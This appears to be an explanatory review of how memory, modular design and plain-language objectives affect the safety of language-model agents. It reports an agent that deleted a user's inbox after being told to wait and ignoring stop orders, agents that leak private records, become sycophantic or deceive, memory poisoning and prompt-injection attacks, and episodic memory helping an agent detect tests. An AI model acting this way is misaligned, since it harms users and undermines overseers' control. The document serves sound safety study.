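# Safety by design in language-model systems: the evidence on limited memory, modularity and steerable objectives

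## Which design features are said to make language-model systems safer, and why?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. On its own, it takes in text and returns text. Products that book travel, write software or handle correspondence combine a model with other software that feeds it information and carries out some of what it writes. Safety by design is the idea that the people who build the system around the model can reduce the harm it does by how they design it. Proposals often share three features: the system keeps little information from one task to the next, it is made of components with limited tasks, and it takes its objectives from instructions in ordinary language.

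### The parts of an email assistant

An assistant that answers email for a medical practice, for example, is built around a language model. The model's knowledge and habits are stored in its weights, the numbers that are set by training and stay fixed in ordinary use. When a patient writes to ask about a prescription, ordinary software called the scaffold picks up the message and assembles the text that the model will receive. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's or the practice's standing instructions, such as to answer politely, never give a diagnosis, and ask a member of staff before moving an appointment. The patient's message comes next, perhaps with earlier messages in the thread. All of this has to fit into the context window, the text that the model can take into account when it produces its next output.

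The model may now write a request to see the calendar. The calendar is one of its tools, which are functions that the scaffold runs at the model's request. The scaffold looks up the free slots, adds them to the text and calls the model again. These steps can repeat many times before the system sends a reply. A model in a scaffold that carries out multi-step tasks in this way is an agent. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is information that the system stores outside the weights and retrieves in later sessions. After the exchange, the scaffold saves a note on the patient's treatment and retrieves it when she writes again next month.

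Only the model itself is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next except its fixed weights. It appears to follow a conversation because the scaffold resends the conversation with every call. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes memory as the part that turns a stateless model into a stateful agent. A dedicated memory store is the most obvious place for memory, but the assistant's sent mail, appointments and files also persist, and any tool that can search them brings their content back into the context window. An assistant that its vendor advertises as having no memory may therefore have a fair amount. In practice, there can be little difference between a memory store and ordinary files. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own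 computer, memory consists of plain text files that the agent reads and writes directly.

The context window is finite, so when a session outgrows it, the scaffold has to drop old text or replace it with a summary, a step that engineers call compaction. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that the lost text can include the safety instructions given at the beginning. A system can therefore lose a crucial instruction within an hour, even if it keeps a patient's history for months.

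### Three claims that a test could refute

Limiting an agent's memory is said to reduce harmful acts, for two reasons. First, an agent can leak what it has stored. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an office assistant that retrieves one diabetic patient's records when another diabetic patient asks about medication, and copies them into its reply. Second, memory lets a bad input persist after the conversation in which it arrived. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a system may store a passing exchange and later reuse it as if it were legitimate knowledge, and it calls for separate controls on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion. Wibowo and Polyzos want designers to treat every memory store as a trust boundary, where the system checks whatever enters or leaves. Both works recommend governing memory, which is a weaker position than claiming that less memory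 is safer. That claim could fail because a memory store can also hold safety instructions, such as "ask before deleting anything". To test it, an experimenter can run the same agent, with the same model and tasks, once with persistent memory and once with less or none. If the run with less or no memory contains at least as many harmful acts, the claim is false for that system.

Dividing a system into components with bounded tasks is said to limit the damage when one fails. A component is a part of a system with its own task, inputs and permissions, and it may itself be a model. A bounded task has a fixed result to deliver and limits on time, resources and authority. The email assistant could have one component that sorts messages, one that drafts replies without access to the address book, and one that sends what a member of staff has approved. If one of them makes a mistake or an attacker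 takes control of it, the harm is expected to stay within what that component was allowed to do. An experimenter can test this by planting a failure in the sorter and looking for harm elsewhere. The bounds have failed if, for example, the sorter's corrupted output leads the sending component to email a patient's file to a stranger. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes organising large undertakings as many such tasks, with budgets and schedules, to make failures less catastrophic.

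The third claim is that a system follows the objectives people give it in words and changes course when they change the words. These are two predictions, and either can fail without the other. An assistant could follow its system prompt for a hundred messages, then depart from it when it receives a kind of message nobody foresaw. Or it could follow the original instruction well but keep following it after people have replaced it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that goals the agent stores as readable, plain-language sentences are much easier to get right than goals engineers encode in a mathematical function.

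If words can change what a system does, its safety depends on whose words reach it. An email assistant reads messages from strangers, and one of them may contain text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Wibowo and Polyzos conclude that prompt-level security is insufficient, because a model has to follow both users' instructions and its safety rules through the same channel. They also want checks outside the model.

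### Properties, choices and enforced rules

Discussions of all three claims easily run together what models happened to be like, what a designer chose, and what an operator enforces.

Some early reassurance about language models came from their weaknesses. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) compared the models of the time with the abilities an AI system might need to seize control from humanity. He judged the probability that they could do so to be low, perhaps very low, most notably because they planned poorly. That was a reasonable assessment of the models of 2024, but nobody had designed the weakness as a safeguard, and it disappears when a developer releases a model that plans better. The weights are also stateless, which is a more durable property, but this gives little protection once somebody attaches a memory store.

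Designers choose whether to include a memory store, how to divide the system into components and how to word the system prompt. Another team can copy, document or reverse these choices. They matter even when the model stays the same, which is why *Harness Matters* (2026) sets out to measure how different scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, affect the security of agents that browse the web. Its experiments ran in controlled web environments, so they are better evidence of how designs compare than of how often a deployed agent would suffer a security failure.

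Many design choices still depend on the model's cooperation. "Never forward medical records" in a system prompt works only when the model complies. An enforced rule holds whatever the model writes. For example, the assistant's mail account may have no permission to delete, or the outgoing server may hold every message until a person releases it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) makes the same point about web browsing, where a defence that relies on the model to resist planted instructions fails as often as the model does. Its own defence, INTACT, aims to avoid that dependence. The experimenters told a model to play a compromised agent that obeys the attacker's text even against the user's task, and examined what the agent could still do. Under INTACT, the model decides about each page element in a separate call that sees only that element, so the attacker's text can influence the decision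 about the attacker's own element but not the decision about, say, the payment button.

An incident from February 2026 shows the difference between instructing a model not to act and preventing it from acting. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, it began to wipe the inbox and continued after she twice ordered it to stop, in different words each time. She ended it by running to the computer and killing the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Her condition existed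 only as a sentence in the context window. If OpenClaw had been using an account without permission to delete, it could not have deleted the emails even after the instruction was lost. Tom's Hardware adds that commenters told Yue OpenClaw has a plain "stop" message hard-coded into it. If they were right, OpenClaw already had an enforced stop command, but her own wordings went to the model as text to interpret.

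A developer can adopt a design choice or an enforced rule, and an outsider can check whether the developer did. A property that models happen to have may also help, but a safety case that relies on it needs to be checked again with every new model.

### Four grades of evidence

Evidence on these claims comes as arguments, demonstrations, controlled comparisons and records from real use.

An argument gives a reason why a design should be safer. The essays by Drexler and by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mainly offer this kind of evidence, since neither compares a system built to its plan with one built otherwise. Arguments can cover systems that do not exist yet and so cannot be tested, but they are a poor guide to how large an effect will be or whether a second effect will cancel it.

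In one of the cases that Al-Tawaha and colleagues report, a committee of outside creditors asks an assistant about the status of a portfolio, and the assistant replies with the number of active deals, 85,088, which it took from an internal record in its memory. This single case is enough to show that an agent can leak information even when its memories are harmless and no one is attacking it. It doesn't show how often such leaks occur, or whether the assistant would have made some other mistake without the memory.

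To find out whether a feature makes a system safer, experimenters need a controlled comparison, which tests the same system with and without that feature while keeping everything else fixed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company, containing 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001. Violations piled up over time whether or not the agent had memory, so the increase alone doesn't show that accumulated memory does harm. The task itself was becoming more dangerous month by month, because Enron was approaching collapse, the volume of mail was surging and the subjects were growing more sensitive.

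Their remedy was to freeze the questions and vary only the memory. They built the agent's memory from the first 200 messages or interactions, then the first 400, and so on, and at each point put the same 40 test messages to it without letting it store them. Each test message also went to the same model, with the same settings, without any memory. They counted a violation against memory only if three conditions held: the answer with memory was unsafe, the matching answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to something the agent had retrieved. For a memory design *a* that has seen ℓ interactions, the rate is

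q_a(ℓ) = (test messages that meet all three conditions) / (all test messages).

The test messages stay the same as ℓ grows, so they cannot explain a rise in q_a(ℓ). The size of the rate calls for caution for two reasons. First, a language model decided what was unsafe, and it agreed with human annotators on about 91% of 855 pairs. Second, one of the two sets of test messages contained only messages on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot run. The researchers say that rates on that set do not estimate how often deployed assistants fail. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* similarly says that the memory research it draws on does not establish a uniform prevalence in deployed systems.

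Records from real use are more realistic than laboratory comparisons but usually less controlled. An agent deleted Yue's emails after she had told it to wait, even though the same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, so a trial on easy material was a bad guide. The cause is uncertain. Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's standing instruction files, but she told an inquirer that she might have missed one. The lost instruction to wait, a leftover "be proactive" instruction, or both may have been to blame. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces the agent's reply, in which it reported that it had now written the approval rule into its persistent memory file. Text in that file survives compaction, so more memory was part of the repair, which complicates the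 case against memory, though the model may still fail to follow the rule.

### Why a less capable system can look safer

Removing memory, splitting up a task or tightening instructions can each make a system worse at its job, and a less capable system also does less harm. This capability confound affects nearly every comparison of designs. Baum expresses takeover risk as R = P_T × P_K, where P_T is the probability that a system is able to take over and P_K is the probability that catastrophe follows if it is able. Either factor can make R low, but if R is low because of P_T, that does not show how the system would behave once it became more able.

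Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, measured the effect in agents that operate a smartphone. They collected 700 moments from real phone interactions at which the next tap decides whether something goes wrong. In one of them the user has asked for a song and the screen shows a subscription page. An agent that stops and asks has acted safely, one that taps "subscribe" has acted unsafely, and one that wanders off to another part of the screen has done neither, though no money has left the account. Most tests would count the last case as harmless along with the first. Tang and colleagues scored the three outcomes separately for eight agents, using the 684 moments that they could score automatically. Four of the agents show the range:

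| Agent | Success on ordinary phone tasks | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Harmless in the loose sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 75.4% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |

AutoGLM 9B is slightly safer than Gemini 3.1 Pro by the last column, which counts every outcome except unsafe actions, but it chose the safe action less than a third as often. Most of its harmlessness came from failing to do anything relevant. That kind of failure became more common when the experimenters took away the agents' view of the screen, as one would expect if it came from a lack of ability. Ability does not determine safety, since Kimi 2.5 and GELab-Zero 4B are about equally good at ordinary tasks but one acts unsafely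 far more often than the other.

Other tests also give some evidence that more capable agents can be less safe. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports that agents sometimes "fail safely" on harder tasks because they plan too poorly to carry out the harm. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), models that produced better plans, articles and code, as rated by a judge model, were also more likely to carry out harmful actions under attack. *LiveClawBench* (2026) attributes much of the unsafe behaviour on assistant tasks to agents that do too much, by gathering information across services or altering persistent files while pursuing the user's request. The most capable model it tested, Kimi-K2.7-Code, scored 51.3 out of 100 on safety, while the highest score was 59.5. This gap is weak evidence by itself, because the comparison uses only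 12 cases and the score combines task completion with deductions for harm.

Safety scores can also reward a system that makes no distinctions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, re-ran four benchmarks of agent safety on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time scores 2π/(1 + π). For R-Judge, π is 0.527, which gives a score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. An email assistant that refused every request would similarly score well on a badly chosen measure.

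Small samples are a further problem, because a strong correlation across a handful of models is weak evidence of a real relationship. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off in which the models better at recognising harmless records were worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

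One partial remedy is to measure how often an agent chose safely among the cases in which it did something relevant. On that measure AutoGLM 9B drops to 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro is at 85.7%. But the two percentages come from different sets of cases, and an agent that can act on only 28.5% of the screens may be acting on the easy ones. A better remedy is to hold the model fixed and vary one design feature, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with memory. This removes the differences between models, but not the loss of ability that the feature itself causes. An assistant with no memory cannot leak last month's correspondence or answer questions about it. Their rate q_a(ℓ) also counts only the messages on which memory made a safe answer unsafe, and leaves out any on which memory made an unsafe answer safe. A separate count of all violations on ordinary message streams, which they ran as a preliminary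 check, avoids that problem, but neither count measures how many patients got the answer they needed.

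## Does a system that remembers less behave more safely?

On the evidence so far, a system that remembers less usually behaves more safely, though the kind of memory matters more than the amount. In the most careful comparison available, agents with persistent memory gave unsafe answers about twice as often as the same agents without it. But a short profile of a user can distort a model's answers more than the full conversation it was drawn from, and some systems avoid harm only because they remember something. There are several separate reasons to expect memory to be dangerous, and each supports a different kind of forgetting.

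### Why memory could cause harm

An agent that begins every session with only its weights and instructions has nowhere to store a plan of its own. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) is about episodic memory, an agent's memory of particular events it took part in. To deceive people over several weeks, an agent has to remember what it has done and what it has told them. Episodic memory could also help it recognize when it is being tested, because it could learn from earlier safety audits when they happen and what they contain, which an agent that forgets everything between sessions cannot do. DeChant adds that episodic information is the easiest kind to withhold, because an agent with internet access can look up almost any fact about the world except its own history, which nobody publishes.

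There is little evidence for this mechanism. In a shorter essay, *Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks*, DeChant calls the risks largely theoretical. The essay cites one experiment, in which GPT-4, under pressure to commit an illegal act in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad. The scratchpad also gave the model room to reason before it acted, so the extra deception may have come from the reasoning. An agent that can write ordinary files can also leave itself a plan without a memory store.

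Private data is a more immediate concern, because it accumulates. If an agent holds records on *n* patients, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ways to send one patient's details to another, which is 2 with two patients and 380 with twenty. This formula doesn't measure how often the agent makes such a mistake. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, warn that sensitive content can accumulate indefinitely where a system has no automatic expiry and users cannot delete entries. Wang, He and colleagues, in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, showed that someone with no inside access to an agent can extract private exchanges from its memory.

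Memory can also make a mistake last and look more certain. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and the experimenters tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agent relied on the claim less after the experimenters edited the notes. In the medical practice's email assistant, "I think I've stopped the blood thinner" could become "patient has stopped the blood thinner". In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories that mixed harmless and misleading entries and let those memories develop over several rounds. Safety declined substantially, and fixed warnings in the prompt were not enough to prevent the decline.

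*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, found that agents that learn from records of their earlier tasks became less safe in high-risk situations, even when all of those tasks were harmless. The researchers think this happens because the records are examples of completing tasks, which strengthen the tendency to act rather than refuse. Adding remembered refusals reduced the decline. Deleting every false or malicious record would not solve this problem, because accurate records of harmless work can also cause it.

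Attackers can exploit the same persistence by getting an agent to store something malicious that will influence it later. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues review, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the stored material corrupted. In other experiments, the attackers couldn't edit the store directly and could only converse with the agent or influence a web page it visited. Deleting the malicious material afterwards may not repair the damage. In agents that build new skills from old ones, deleting the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all. Some reported success rates overstate how often attacks work, because they cover only the attempts in which the malicious content had already reached the memory. If half of all attempts get that far and 80% of those succeed,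 the attack works 40% of the time.

Drift in long conversations, by contrast, needs no persistent memory. It happens inside the context window, where the safety instructions become a shrinking share of the text and each model reply becomes input for the next. The instructions are still there, but the model gives them less weight, whereas Yue's instruction to OpenClaw disappeared when the scaffold compacted the session. Removing the memory store would not help with drift, but starting a new conversation might.

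### Testing the same questions against a growing memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiment is mainly relevant to private data and lasting mistakes. It used 40 fixed test messages and paired runs without memory. If the agent had been able to store the first round of test messages, the second round would have measured a memory that already contained them.

Suppose that after 2,000 interactions an agent answers 17 of the 40 messages unsafely. On two of them the model without memory is unsafe as well, so memory gets no blame. On a third, the unsafe content does not appear in anything the agent retrieved. That leaves 14, and the memory-induced violation rate is

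q_a(2,000) = 14/40 = 0.35.

The researchers used two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar, as well as real Enron mailboxes. The registrar's stream includes students who are easy to confuse, such as James Wong and James Wang. Eight memory designs processed these streams:

| Design | What it keeps | What it retrieves |
|---|---|---|
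| Full memory | Every message, word for word | Everything, in order |
| Short-term memory | A fixed number of recent messages | The most recent ones |
| Long-term memory | Every message, word for word | Those closest in meaning to the new message |
| Generative Agents | Every message, plus the model's reflections on them | A mix of recent, important and similar items |
| MemoryBank | Summaries of blocks of time, in place of the originals | Similar summaries |
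| Self-Controlled Memory | Every message and a summary of each | Similar items that a model has filtered |
| MemGPT | Several tiers, with repeated summaries of older material | Similar items, with some tiers taking priority |
| MemTree | A tree that merges related items into summaries | Similar branches, largely regardless of date |

On the invented streams, MemTree, Self-Controlled Memory, Generative Agents and long-term memory reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, or 12 to 20 of the 40 messages. Short-term memory mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, regardless of how much history had accumulated. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, at 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in the same order.

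The researchers attribute much of the difference to how widely a design searches. In an office where dozens of students ask about the same waiver, a design that retrieves whatever is closest in meaning will often retrieve another student's waiver. A design with short-term memory will already have discarded it. This suggests that a designer could get much of the benefit of forgetting by limiting what the agent retrieves, for instance to the records of the person writing, though the experiment did not test that.

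The researchers also blame summaries, and they have a good example. An agent had processed two emails about severance pay, one granting an employee £15,000 and the other granting a colleague £25,000. It summarised them as "£15K–£25K for European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which nobody had approved. Summaries are less convincing as a general explanation. The researchers name Generative Agents as a design that often retrieves summaries, but their own scoring gives it only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than four of the other designs. Long-term memory retrieves no summaries, and its rate rose too. Eight designs that differ in several ways at once are too few to isolate the effect of summaries.

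A rising rate might depend on the order in which messages arrived rather than on their content. To check, the researchers kept the test messages and the amount of memory fixed and shuffled the history, first in blocks of 50 interactions and then individually. The upward trend largely survived the block shuffle, and several designs still showed it after the full shuffle. MemTree's rate dropped substantially under the full shuffle, which makes sense because it merges items as they arrive. Accumulated content therefore seems to be the main cause, but the shuffling cannot show whether the quantity of content matters or whether a few especially risky messages cause most of the rise.

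### How much of the rate is real?

The highest rates come from test messages that the researchers chose because memory had already failed on them. This selection inflates the effect and biases the results towards showing harm from memory, because it excludes any message on which memory only prevents harm. The randomly chosen messages are better evidence. On those, the rate started lower but also rose as memory accumulated.

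The automated judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, is less reliable than its 91% agreement with human annotation suggests, because most answers were safe and easy to agree on. It attributed 161 violations to memory. Human annotation confirmed only 81 of them and found none that the judge had missed. On the registrar's messages, human annotation confirmed just 29% of the judge's findings. If half of the 14 violations in the example above were false alarms, the rate would fall from 0.35 to about 0.18.

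Some of the false alarms involved people receiving their own information. In the registrar's office, a student, Michelle Johnston, asked for proof of her graduation status, and the agent told her that her application had conditional approval. The paper gives this as an example of a confidentiality violation. The answer was safe by the standard of the paper's own human audit, which treats giving students their own records as normal work.

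Al-Tawaha and colleagues accept that their rates are upper bounds, but argue that the judge's errors raise every point on the curve equally and so cannot create an upward trend. That is doubtful for at least one kind of error, in which the judge mistakes a student's own record for somebody else's. This can only happen if the agent has retrieved the student's own record, and more students have one the longer the agent has been running. These mistakes account for 26 of the 159 disagreements between judge and annotator, so they are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

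The rate also doesn't subtract the violations that memory prevents. Suppose that in the worked example memory also turned three unsafe answers into safe ones. The agent would give 17 unsafe answers with memory and 5 without, a net increase of 12 in 40, or 0.30, while the published measure would still be 0.35. In the human audit of 855 pairs of answers, annotators found 83 unsafe answers without memory (9.7%) and 177 with it (20.7%). These totals count every unsafe answer, so the difference already accounts for any harm that memory prevented, and memory still increases unsafe answers after both corrections.

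Those percentages cover only the study's test messages. For ordinary mail, the researchers plotted running totals of violations, and the total for the agent without memory stayed below those for the agents with memory throughout. They give no overall rates, so readers can't tell whether memory doubled the violations there or added a few per cent. The study is a preprint under review at the NeurIPS conference, and nobody appears to have repeated it yet.

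Monitoring what the agent retrieves may remove some of the risk without removing memory. A violation of this kind requires the agent to retrieve something unsuitable, so a monitor can inspect the retrieved material before the model answers and, if necessary, make it answer without memory. The monitor tested in the study caught 97.0% of violations in the medical stream and 98.4% in the registrar's. Its combined scores for recall and precision, 0.692 and 0.573, imply that roughly half of its alarms were false in the medical stream and three in five in the registrar's. It was also predicting the automated judge's labels, which were themselves imperfect.

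### Agents that act on a computer

Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran a second experiment with OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw. In each of 20 tasks, the agent's memory contained a note it had written about a routine job, such as checking that a service was running. Following the note uncritically would expose passwords or other credentials. The experiment needed no judge because the experimenters planted unique strings as credentials and searched the agent's replies, files and tool log for them. Before each task, they added harmless, unrelated developer work to the memory, in amounts of 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

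The failure rate rose with the amount of added text in all seven combinations of model and agent tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 in the OpenClaw scaffold but reached 0.30 in SecLaw, although with 20 tasks that is a difference between two failures and six. None of the agents ever pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

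The dangerous note was present at every length and only the amount of text around it changed, so the experiment tested distraction rather than the leaking of stored secrets. The researchers suggest that safety instructions may lose influence as the memory grows, or that frequent mentions of configuration files and services may make handling credentials look routine. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the added text was both long and about software. Using the same amount of text about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, might separate them.

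### Long conversations

Companies had noticed something similar in chatbots years earlier. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he did not love his spouse, one of several episodes that *Bing Unbound* collects. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* then announced that very long sessions could confuse the model, and capped conversations at 5 turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day, with the context cleared after each session. The cap was enforced, so users could not persuade the model to grant a sixth turn. Microsoft soon relaxed it, either because it was unpopular or because it had been cautious. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reports an increase from 6 turns per session to 10, and to 120 per day. The announcement of the cap included figures on how long people chatted, but none on how the model's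 behaviour changed with conversation length.

In August 2025, the family of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company then published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which said that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", according to the press report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The admission is good evidence that the problem exists, because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

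The controlled experiments on long conversations mostly measure how well models do tasks rather than how safely they behave. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) compared giving models complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem with revealing the same instructions piece by piece over several turns. When the instructions came in pieces, performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. Most of the drop came from models becoming less reliable rather than less able. Once a model had made a mistake, it tended not to recover.

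Giving a model its instructions in pieces is a poor way to measure the effect of a conversation's length alone, because the model has to start with some of the instructions missing. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models fail because the interaction with the user leaves them with the wrong idea of what the user wants. They substantially reduced the loss in performance with a method aimed at this misunderstanding. If they are right, restating the whole request helps more than merely starting a new conversation.

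Another possible cause is the model's own earlier output, which it reads again at every turn. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 such conversations with five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages but replaced every model reply except the last with the single word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 0.069, and it was 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply. Almost all of the benefit there therefore came from removing what the model had said rather than from shortening the conversation.

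Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than it did with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure is probably too high, because each conversation offered about six chances to improve and the researchers had picked conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements changed nothing, so clearing the whole history discards a lot of harmless text to remove an occasional damaging reply.

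These results seem to conflict with the experiment on OpenClaw and SecLaw, where adding irrelevant text alone caused more failures. Both may be right, because the conversations that Li and colleagues replayed were only a few turns long and their tasks had no safety rule for the model to forget. A model that forgets a requirement halfway through a program could presumably forget a safety instruction in the same way, but neither Li and colleagues nor Laban and Hayashi tested this.

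### Memory about the user

A system that remembers its users can also become sycophantic, agreeing with them or flattering them too much. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without the material from those two weeks, and used another model to judge whether each answer acknowledged any wrongdoing by the user.

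The largest increases in excessive agreement generally came from memory profiles, which condense what a system knows about a user, as commercial assistants do. With a profile, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. For all three, the profile had a larger effect than the conversations, which averaged 34,416 tokens. Replacing long histories with short profiles would therefore reduce what is stored but, with these three models, increase excessive agreement. For Llama 4 Scout, however, the conversations raised agreement by 25% and the profile had no significant effect.

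Some of the increase in agreeableness has nothing to do with personal information. Invented conversations also made Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro more agreeable, by 15% and 9%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either conversations or profiles, which suggests, though from only one model, that memory does not inevitably make a model more agreeable. The study is limited because all the participants were students and their conversations had taken place with GPT 4.1 Mini, so the other models were reading replies they had not written.

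Jain and colleagues also tested whether models slanted explanations of political topics towards the user's views. The models did so only when they could infer those views. Participants judged that GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. In those cases, the explanations moved towards the user's position by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. Because this harm depended on accurate memory, a better memory would make it worse.

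Personal memory can also weaken refusals. Guo, Guo and colleagues found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that harmless facts about a user can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate. For example, a note that the user teaches chemistry might make a dangerous question look like lesson preparation. Sometimes the user is in fact preparing a lesson, so telling the model to ignore such facts is an unattractive solution.

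### When remembering prevents harm

Remembering less can also make a system less safe, because some requests look harmless without the messages that came before them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* points out that people can spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking messages. A chatbot that cleared its context after every message would answer each one without detecting the pattern.

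Other answers are dangerous only for certain users. Advice to try fasting, for example, could harm a user who mentioned an eating disorder last month. *PerMemSafe* tests agents on cases where the relevant circumstances emerge gradually and indirectly over long conversations. Even the best agent was safe only about half the time, so having a memory is not enough to get these cases right. But a system with no memory could get them right only by asking about the user's circumstances or by being cautious with everyone.

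A memory that holds only past violations can act as a safeguard. In *Learning Safe Robot Planning from Unsafe Experiences*, a robot-planning system stored examples of unsafe instructions and blocked new instructions that resembled them. It was safe 94% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline, and it completed 97% of its tasks, so it did not become safer by doing nothing. The researchers call these experiments preliminary.

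OpenAI uses a similar idea in ChatGPT. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about signs of suicide, self-harm or violence in a user's earlier conversations. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. In internal tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gives no starting rates and does not say whether these figures are relative increases or percentage points. If 40% of responses were safe before, a 52% improvement could bring the rate to either 61% or 92%.

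The notes can't explain all of the improvement either. The same update also trained the model to pay more attention to warning signs, and its safe responses improved by 50% and 16% within single conversations, where notes from earlier ones should make little difference. Still, these notes have little in common with the memory designs that did badly in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiment. They hold one kind of information about one person, and they expire. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain mistakes. A mistaken note that a user may be violent will affect that user's later conversations until the system deletes it.

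## Do limits on memory hold in working systems, and what do they cost?

In current systems, the weights are almost the only place where the limit on memory holds. There is no good evidence that any widely used model changes its weights during use, but the products built around these models save notes, summaries and profiles, and save more than they did two years ago. When a system does forget, it often keeps the task but loses the rules for carrying it out.

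### How a stateless model comes to remember

A stateless model can get its memory from several kinds of saved text. The agent may write notes to a file and read them when the next session starts. If there are too many notes to reread, the scaffold can keep them in a retrieval store and search for the entries closest to the current request. One instance (a running copy of a model) can also leave a message for another. Within a long session, compaction replaces earlier text with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that scaffolds usually start compaction when the text fills about 90–95% of the context window, and have the model write the summary.

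Suppose that on Monday a developer asks a coding agent to replace the date-handling code in a booking system, and tells it in the chat not to touch the billing folder. The agent edits twenty files, notices that the old code mishandles leap years, and saves a note listing the ten files still to do. On Tuesday she opens a new session. The edited files and the note are still there, but the chat is gone, so she repeats the billing rule. That afternoon the session outgrows the context window, and the summary that replaces the earlier conversation lists the remaining files but omits the rule, which isn't in the code or the note either. On Wednesday a second instance takes over, with a message from the first telling it to finish the files in the note. It has the edited files and the note but not the rule, so if one of the remaining files is in the billing folder, it has no reason to avoid editing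 that file. It also doesn't know that the old code mishandles leap years, because nobody saved that.

### What the products keep

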